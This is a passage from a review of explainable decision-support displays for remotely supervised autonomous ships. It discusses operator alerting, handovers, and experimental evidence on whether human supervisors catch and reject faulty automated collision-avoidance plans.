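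The *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* proposes software that would combine three kinds of input: the state of the ship's systems, including the CPA and the rule applied; the conditions around the ship, such as traffic, visibility and link quality; and signs of the operator's state, such as slow responses, recent interventions and measures of workload. An "explanation manager" would then choose whether to show an overview, the reasons, the uncertainty, the alternatives or instructions for an emergency takeover. The system would record what it showed, so that investigators could later compare each explanation with what the operator did. The review reports no test of this framework.

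The closest supporting evidence is on adaptive automation, which moves tasks between people and machines. Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, pooled experiments and found that it reliably lowered workload and moderately improved performance. An adaptive display changes only the information and leaves the operator with the same decision, so these gains may not carry over.

Measuring the operator's workload is also difficult. Electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, can show changes in workload. According to Idesis and colleagues, analysts typically calculate the signal over 30 seconds, though some use windows of about 3 seconds to follow faster changes. If the operator had one minute's notice, half of it would pass before the display could respond to a full 30-second sample. Idesis and colleagues also note that few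 researchers have studied displays that adapt to a person's mental state in safety-critical work.

A faster sensor would not settle what the display should do, because the same measured workload could have causes that need opposite responses. If an operator's workload rises while they study the turn to starboard, they may have too much to read, in which case the software should remove the reasons for the turn. Or they may be struggling because they cannot see why own ship is turning, and removing the reasons would make matters worse. A display would also be harder to learn if operators could not see why it changes.

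Without attaching sensors to the operator, software can record when they last opened the ship's display, whether another alert is still open and how long they have taken to respond during the watch. These records are a better starting point than EEG for adapting what the display shows, because an operator who has not looked at the ship's display for half an hour needs the basic picture whatever their brain activity.

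### Calling an operator to one ship among several

MUNIN, a European research project on unmanned merchant ships that ran from 2012 to 2015, planned a shore centre for about 100 ships. Porathe, who led the work on its design, describes three control rooms, each with six operators and a supervisor. On the open ocean with little traffic, each operator would look after about six ships and spend ten minutes an hour on each, leaving 50 minutes between visits to the same ship. The encounter in the running example takes 20 minutes from first detection to collision, so it could begin and end while the operator was looking at the other five. Regular visits keep the operator familiar with the ships, but the operator still needs alerts.

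Porathe therefore sketched a "Quickly Getting into the Loop Display" for an operator who responds to an alert without knowing what has happened. Its layout is always the same, so that operators can learn it in training:

- The border is yellow for information, orange for a warning and red for an alarm.
- An icon shows the kind of problem. For a close encounter, it shows the other ship's type, size and angle as they would look from the bridge.
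- A countdown shows how long remains before the system acts.
- Another symbol combines wind and current with visibility, including whether Rule 19 applies.
- A short text describes the problem, the rule and the planned action, beside a chart or camera picture.
- A button lets the operator start the planned action at once.

In the running example, three minutes after first detection, the icon would show a ship seen from her port bow. The text might read: "Crossing vessel to starboard, CPA 0 in 17 minutes. Rule 15, give way. Turning 30° to starboard in 3 minutes." An operator who needed the 172 seconds in the time budget would finish eight seconds before the turn. In Porathe's example the countdown is at 36 seconds, so an operator who took as long as the car drivers to leave other work would have nine seconds to read the screen.

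The system acts when the countdown ends, even if nobody has answered or the link has failed, so an operator who reads slowly has in effect approved the turn. A button to wait another minute would make that choice deliberate, provided the display also showed how much the delay would reduce the CPA. For a turn planned six minutes after first detection, waiting one more minute would reduce it from 1.02 to 0.95 miles.

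Porathe presents the display as an early sketch for later testing, and acknowledges that it would not appear if the software had not detected the problem. The display could help operators quickly understand situations the software has recognised, but they would still need the radar picture to find the ones it has missed.

In his paper on alarms and handovers, Porathe asks whether an operator should have six seconds or six minutes to respond. An officer following the traffic from the bridge may need only seconds, but someone who has been busy with another ship is more likely to need minutes. He proposes operator readiness levels, which the software could use to estimate how quickly an operator will respond. A centre could vary an operator's level during a shift, assigning several ships at sea for part of it and a single ship during mooring. In the running encounter, the software could give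 less notice to an operator assigned only to own ship, and alert an operator with six ships as soon as the track was reliable.

Porathe also insists that the automation must keep control of the ship and carry out a safe fallback until the operator is ready to take over. He considers it safer for the operator to set a course and speed or drag a waypoint than to steer manually, since people who supervise automatic ships for years may lose the skill of steering by hand.

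The SEAMLESS project has brought the idea of changing screens closer to operational use. An alert brings up a full overview of one ship. According to Krogness, Morten Ingebretsen of the manufacturer Kongsberg Maritime compares this overview with the one crews already have for the remotely operated *Reach Remote 1*. Porathe's display instead shows a few selected items. The two could be used in sequence, so that the operator judges the plan from Porathe's quick display and sees the full overview when taking control. If the full overview came first, the operator would have to search it while the countdown ran.

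In late May 2026, the project showed in the Oslofjord that several vessels can be managed as one fleet, but Krogness reports no measurements of how well the operators understood each ship. Research gives little guidance on how many ships to assign to each operator. In *Design Principles for Human–Autonomy Interaction in the Maritime Domain*, Saghafian, Park and colleagues (2025) based their review of the move from ship to shore on only eight publications and concluded that research and practice lag behind the technology.

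A rough calculation shows why a centre needs a plan for simultaneous alerts. Suppose each ship raises two alerts in a four-hour watch, at random times, and each takes six minutes to handle. While an operator with six ships handles an alert from one, the other five raise alerts at an average rate of 10 per watch, or 0.25 every six minutes. The chance that at least one arrives in that time is 1 − e^(−0.25), or about 22%. With three ships it is about 10%. Ships in the same waters meet fog and heavy traffic together, so the real chance could be higher.

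SEAMLESS passes the second ship to another crew, which also starts without knowing the traffic. The handover should therefore include the countdown, the planned manoeuvre and any order the first crew has already sent. If the first operator spends a minute on the ship before passing it on, the second crew begins the 172 seconds with a minute less to spare.

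## Checking that operators reject bad plans

An operator can read and fully understand a planned manoeuvre in good time and still approve it when they should reject it. If the software has missed a small fishing boat on own ship's new track, the operator can correctly answer every question about the turn, the rule and the CPA in a situation awareness test without noticing the boat, which is the reason to reject the turn.

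To find out whether operators would stop a bad plan, researchers have to mix bad plans in with the good ones. If every plan in a test is good, a participant who approves everything without looking gets a perfect score. Researchers also have to decide beforehand which plans are bad, so that they can tell sensible refusals from needless ones.

### Correct acceptance and correct rejection

Researchers report the share of good plans that operators approve (correct acceptances) and the share of bad plans that they reject (correct rejections). A single accuracy figure combines the two and mostly reflects how operators handle good plans, since there are usually more of them.

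The figures below are invented. Operators judge 90 good plans and 10 bad ones, first without a new display and then with it.

| | Without the display | With the display |
|---|---|---|
| Good plans accepted (of 90) | 81 (90%) | 86 (96%) |
| Bad plans rejected (of 10) | 5 (50%) | 4 (40%) |
| Right decisions (of 100) | 86 | 90 |
| Bad plans let through | 5 | 6 |

With the display, overall accuracy rises by four points, but operators accept one more bad plan. Whether this is an improvement depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. If accepting a bad plan is *k* times as harmful as rejecting a good one, the total harm is 9 + 5*k* without the display and 4 + 6*k* with it. The display therefore increases total harm when *k* is greater than 5, which seems likely if a bad plan could cause a collision.

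The answer also depends on how often the system plans badly. If only 1 plan in 1,000 were bad and operators' error rates stayed the same, then over 10,000 plans the display would prevent 555 needless refusals but lead operators to accept one more bad plan, so the break-even value of *k* would be 555. Needless refusals also carry some risk, because each one may put a person in charge, at short notice, of a ship they cannot see.

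Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, helps explain what has changed. It separates the ability to tell good plans from bad ones, written d′, from the general readiness to refuse. If z(p) is the point on a standard normal curve with a proportion p of the curve below it:

d′ = z(share of bad plans rejected) − z(share of good plans rejected)

Without the display: z(0.50) − z(0.10) = 0 + 1.28 = 1.28

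With the display: z(0.40) − z(0.044) = −0.25 + 1.70 = 1.45

The operators have become slightly better at telling good plans from bad, but they now refuse fewer of both. If they still refused a tenth of the good plans, they would catch about 57% of the bad ones at a d′ of 1.45. Given these figures, a designer would try to restore the operators' caution before removing any information.

With only ten bad plans, a difference of one could easily be chance. To detect a fall from 50% to 40% four times out of five, researchers would need about 384 judgements of bad plans for each display:

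n = 7.84 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6) / 0.1² ≈ 384

If one plan in ten were bad, each display would need 3,840 judgements. Experimenters therefore use many more bad plans than an operator would meet at sea. Participants who have already caught a few bad plans are likely to stay more suspicious than operators whose system has worked for months, so the rejection rates from such tests are probably too high.

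### Choosing plans for unmanned vehicles

The clearest evidence that a display can improve both rates comes from the experiment in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, by Mercado and others. For each mission, software recommended one plan for a group of unmanned vehicles and offered a second as a fallback. Participants had to weigh the recommendation against the commander's wishes and incoming intelligence messages, and it was sometimes wrong. Every participant used three versions of the display:

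- The basic version showed only the plans.
- The next version added reasons, such as vehicle speed and sensor coverage, as text and as a wheel of coloured wedges.
- The fullest version also showed uncertainty, with see-through wedges and icons and a line of text saying, for example, that nobody knew how fog would affect speed.

*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) reports correct acceptances and correct rejections separately. With reasons on the screen, participants accepted 87% of the good recommendations and rejected 67% of the bad ones, which was 11 and 12 points more than with the basic version. The correct rejection rate with the basic version was therefore about 55%, only slightly better than chance. Adding uncertainty raised correct acceptance by only another two points, to 89%, but correct rejection by 14 points, to 81%. Applying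 the formula for d′ to these averages gives roughly 0.8, 1.6 and 2.1 for the three versions, so people became much better at telling good plans from bad ones.

A test of understanding could easily miss the value of showing uncertainty. In *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, participants who monitored the robotic mule understood its reasoning better and predicted its future state better when the display included the robot's predictions, but adding uncertainty did not improve their awareness further. Those participants had no plan to accept or refuse, so the tasks differ too much for a firm comparison. Still, a designer who measured only awareness might well have removed the uncertainty information, which most helped Mercado's participants refuse bad plans.

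Two features of Mercado's experiment made bad plans easier to reject than they would be at sea. The information behind each recommendation was always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong, so participants could trust it and question only the conclusion. If a collision avoidance system misses a vessel, the reasons it shows will also omit that vessel. Participants also had a second plan to choose if they rejected the first, whereas a remote operator may have to devise a manoeuvre.

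Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020), in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, found a similar result in a simulation where software helped people defend a base with a mixed team of unmanned vehicles. The first version of the display showed a map with the vehicles and proposed routes, the second added the software's reasoning, and the third added the uncertainties in its plans. Participants performed better with the fuller versions, and their trust in the software better matched how trustworthy it was. They took longer to respond, unlike Mercado's participants, but did not report significantly more workload.

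In an earlier experiment by Stowers and others, which Bhaskara also describes, the uncertainty text named an unknown, such as how long a search would take, and then the assumption the software had used in its place. The equivalent in the running encounter would be "Target's intentions unknown; assumes it holds course and speed". An operator who reads this knows what could make the plan fail and can watch for it.

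### Wright's convoy experiments

More information does not always help people catch errors. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), 60 people with an average age of 21 supervised a convoy of three vehicles in a simulated town. When the convoy approached a possible hazard on its route, software called RoboLeader recommended a detour, and the participant accepted or rejected it. Messages from a commander showed whether the hazard was still there. Over three missions, 6 of the 18 recommendations were wrong. Participants also had to watch camera pictures for threats and answer the commander's questions.

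The researchers divided the participants into three groups of 20. One group saw only the recommendation. Another also saw the reason, such as dense fog in the area. The last group saw the reason and how many hours ago the software had received the report.

| Display | Wrong recommendations accepted (of 6) | Right recommendations rejected (of 12) | Correct decisions (of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 3.25 | 0.85 | 14.1 |
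| With the reason | 1.14 | 1.10 | 15.7 |
| With the reason and the age of the report | 2.65 | 0.75 | 14.7 |

Without reasons, participants accepted more than half of the wrong recommendations. Giving a reason cut that number by almost two thirds, but the age of the report brought most of the errors back. The groups did not differ significantly in how many right recommendations they rejected. The total number of correct decisions rose by only 1.6 out of 18, just short of statistical significance, so looking at the total alone would miss the much larger change in how many wrong recommendations participants accepted.

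Other common measures would have been misleading. Comprehension scores did not differ significantly between the groups. The group that saw the age of the report perceived its surroundings better than the group that saw only the reason, but accepted more than twice as many wrong recommendations. The participants who caught the most errors gave the software the lowest usability ratings and trusted it less than the group that saw the age of the report. Catching the software in several mistakes is a good reason to rate it low, so a designer who chose between these displays by satisfaction scores would probably have rejected the one that helped participants catch the most errors.

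The task design suggests that the reason helped because it named something participants could check against a source other than RoboLeader. The commander's messages contained the evidence against each wrong recommendation, and participants could tell from the reason "dense fog" which message to check. If the commander had reported that the fog had cleared, the detour was unnecessary.

It is less clear why showing the report's age did harm. Wright and colleagues consider the age ambiguous information that encouraged complacency, meaning that people went along with the software instead of checking it. A four-hour-old report of fog might be out of date, but participants could not tell from its age alone whether to reject the detour. Alternatively, the extra line may have made the recommendation look more thorough. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, or show whether the problem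 was the ambiguity or simply the amount of text.

This result seems to be a reason not to show the age of data on a ship's display, but an operator who does not know that a position is old may trust it too much. A designer can avoid the ambiguity by also showing how far the target may have moved. If the last AIS report from a target at 12 knots is four minutes old, the target has moved about 0.8 miles. The display could then read "Position 4 min old, may be 0.8 miles out", so that the operator can judge how much the age matters.

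In Wright and colleagues' second experiment, participants received information about the suggested detour as well as the current route. Showing the reason for the recommendation then made little difference to complacency, perhaps because people could compare the routes themselves. Showing the age of the report again appeared to do harm, with worse performance and quicker decisions. People with information about both routes rejected more recommendations, whatever the display showed. Performance also varied more with individual traits than in the first experiment, so an average across operators could hide some who check very little. These results are a reason to let ship operators examine alternative manoeuvres directly, and to test the display on the people who will use it.

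Neither experiment put much time pressure on the decision itself. Participants had 15 seconds to acknowledge a recommendation, but the simulation then paused until they chose. In a real encounter, an operator has to check the reason against the radar while the target closes, and may skip that check and lose the benefit of being given a reason.

### Evidence from navigation

The maritime experiments do not yet show whether remote operators reject bad planned manoeuvres shown on their screens. *When Transparency Fails* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2022) came close, using a simplified collision avoidance task in which an aid gave advice that was highly reliable but sometimes wrong. In some encounters, the advice came with a single measure of confidence, linked to how difficult the encounter actually was. Participants who followed the advice passed at safer distances, but showing the confidence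 measure did not make participants follow the advice more often overall or make their manoeuvres safer.

A large shift towards following good advice and rejecting bad advice is unlikely, because the safety of the manoeuvres did not change, although such a shift could have left overall compliance the same. Compliance and safety may have stayed the same because a single number gives people nothing to check. If the display in the running example read "confidence 70%", the operator could not tell whether the doubt concerned the target's course, the classification of the encounter or a weak echo on the new track. The experiment is therefore evidence against showing a single confidence number, but it is little evidence about showing reasons or the cause of the uncertainty.

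*Navigators' views of a collision avoidance decision support system for maritime navigation* (Aylward, Weber and colleagues, 2022) examines Wärtsilä's Advanced Intelligent Manoeuvring, a commercial product that proposes changes of course or speed on an electronic chart and can simulate how the situation would develop. Nineteen Swedish navigators, seven of them final-year students, sailed three scenarios of about 25 minutes in bridge simulators, some with the system and some without. Each scenario had three ships, with a participant on each bridge. In group interviews afterwards, the navigators described the system as an advisory tool for visualising how traffic might develop, something most of them find difficult at present.

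The interviewees' interest in seeing the future situation matches what Madsen's students asked for. But interviews cannot show how many poor suggestions a navigator would refuse, and 15 of the 19 already had a positive attitude to automated decision support. The researchers set the minimum CPA at 0.5 miles, but a suggestion can meet that target and still be poor. In the running encounter, a turn of just over 10° to starboard would achieve half a mile. A program seeking the smallest sufficient turn would propose it, although Rule 8 requires a change large enough for the other crew to notice, and they might miss one this small.

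The system also assumes that other ships will keep their course and speed. When two ships use such software, each display can show a safe pass that the other ship's manoeuvre will prevent. Suppose own ship turns 30° to starboard just as the target turns 30° to port. Each system predicts a CPA of 1.46 miles. The actual relative velocity, (−16.4, −16.4) knots, points straight from the target to own ship, so the two collide after 14.6 minutes. The target's turn is the mistake, because under Rule 17 a stand-on vessel that decides to act must not turn to port for a vessel on her port side if she can avoid it. The operator was right to approve own ship's turn, but now has to abandon it.

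A test that ends when the operator presses "approve" would not show whether the operator later notices that the manoeuvre isn't working. If the scenario continues and the target's bearing is still 045° after five minutes, when it should have moved to 039°, the researchers can record how long the operator takes to notice.

The most recent evidence is a survey of attitudes, reported in *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, which gave respondents no bad plan to reject. They tended to disagree that the simulated assistant was deceptive or unreliable, but were neutral on statements expressing trust in it. In written comments, some expected officers to stop thinking for themselves, and others worried that junior officers would never learn to judge traffic. Respondents also pointed out that failed sensors or jammed satellite positioning could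 make the advice wrong, and doubted whether the assistant could handle a sequence of encounters.

One respondent thought the assistant would help young officers by giving them confidence. That confidence is dangerous when the advice is wrong, but it will look purely beneficial in a survey that contains only correct advice. Researchers could keep the same sequence of questions but make a third of the advice wrong, then count how many people changed a correct decision to a wrong one and how many did the reverse.

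### When a display exposes a fault and when it persuades

One interpretation of these experiments is that transparency helps people catch errors. Mercado's participants rejected more bad recommendations as more information was added, and in Wright's first experiment, showing the reason for a recommendation removed most of the wrong acceptances. The opposing view is that a well-drawn plan persuades people to accept it. Madsen and colleagues saw passive decisions among people who preferred projections, and control room crews with extra displays detected fewer deviations. Errors also returned in Wright's last group, which fits this view, although the persuasive element there was a line of text rather than a drawing.

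Both effects could occur on the same ship, because plans can be bad in different ways. The table lists five faulty plans for the example encounter, each of which would look reasonable on part of the display.

| Faulty plan | What makes it look good | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| 10° to starboard at once | Turns the right way, under the right rule | Size of the turn in figures; CPA of 0.49 miles beside the minimum |
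| 30° to port at once | CPA of 1.46 miles, as for the starboard turn | Time marks showing own ship crossing ahead; a mark for breaking Rule 15 |
| 30° to starboard after 12 minutes | Same track shape as the good plan | Start time; CPA of 0.58 miles calculated from that time |
| Hold course, target classed as overtaking | Track and labels agree with each other | Measured bearing of 45° beside the overtaking limit of 112.5° |
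| 30° to starboard towards an undetected boat | Correct rule, correct turn, good CPA to the target | Radar echo without a detection mark |

In the top three rows, the software has an accurate picture of the traffic but chooses a poor plan. The CPA, start time and rule describe that plan accurately, so showing more of these details helps. Mercado's experiment tested roughly this situation. In the fourth row, the software misjudges the situation. The label "overtaking" reveals the mistake only if the operator compares it with the target's bearing, much as Wright's participants could compare RoboLeader's fog with the commander's message. In the fifth, a vessel is missing from the software's traffic picture, so a longer explanation could make the operator more confident without helping them find the error.

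The features that expose faults put the software's claims beside evidence operators can inspect, such as detection marks on the raw radar picture or the measured angle next to a rule label. A stated assumption such as "target holds course" is more useful than a percentage. A comparison that includes the chosen manoeuvre's disadvantages can give the operator a reason to reject the plan.

The most persuasive display features let an operator approve a plan without looking at the traffic. Examples are an animation of a safe pass, a large CPA figure and a countdown that ends in the planned turn. These features can stay, but for each one, a test should include a plan that it makes look better than it is.

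A designer could also ask the operator for a quick judgement before showing the plan. In the running example, the operator would see the target on the radar and choose "starboard", "port", "slow" or "hold", and the screen would then show whether the system's plan matched. A mismatch would prompt the operator to look more closely. This should help with the first four faults but do little about the fifth, because an operator who had overlooked the boat would choose starboard too. It would also add perhaps ten seconds to each alert, and operators might start choosing whatever they expected the system to choose. The experiments discussed here did not compare this method with an ordinary display.

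### After the operator refuses

Rejecting a plan makes the ship safer only if a better manoeuvre follows. The operator's simplest response is to choose the planner's next-best manoeuvre, as Mercado's participants did with their second plan. This works when the planner has weighed the options badly. If the planner has missed the fishing boat, its second choice won't account for the boat either, and could be a 15° or 45° turn that passes just as close.

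A more useful control would let the operator correct the reason for the bad plan. The review of the SAT model describes an operator who sees that software is applying three constraints, knows that one no longer matters, and tells the software to ignore it. Equivalent controls for a ship would let the operator mark an undetected vessel on the radar picture, change an encounter from overtaking to crossing, or raise the minimum CPA, and the planner would then recalculate. This takes less skill than steering from ashore, but the display must show the operator the assumptions behind the plan. The system should also keep the correction until the operator removes it, or the planner could produce the same bad plan when it runs again a few seconds later.

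With the assumed times from the earlier budget, the operator needs 172 seconds to refuse the first plan and another 115 to read, judge and approve the second, or 4.8 minutes in total. Own ship must begin a 30° turn within 6.3 minutes to keep a CPA of 1 mile, which leaves about a minute and a half. If the system waits three minutes for a steady track before it raises the alert, the second approval comes after 7.8 minutes and the same turn gives a CPA of only 0.89 miles. Own ship could then still keep 1 mile if it started slowing to 6 knots within another minute, or started a 60° turn within another five. The replacement plans shown should therefore start at the time the operator is likely to approve them.

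When there is no time for a second plan, the operator can order a course and speed directly or start a prepared fallback such as slowing down. Holding the present course while deciding is the worst choice in the running example, since the CPA on that course is zero. If the ship carries on as before when the operator refuses a plan, holding course becomes the default. The refusal button should show what the ship will do next, for example "Refuse and slow to 6 knots".

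Tests need to keep tracking the ship after the operator rejects a plan. A refusal that comes two minutes too late, or one followed by a turn to port across the target's bow, still counts as a correct rejection. Researchers can detect both failures by recording the final CPA, any breach of the COLREGs and when the ship began to respond, alongside the two rates.
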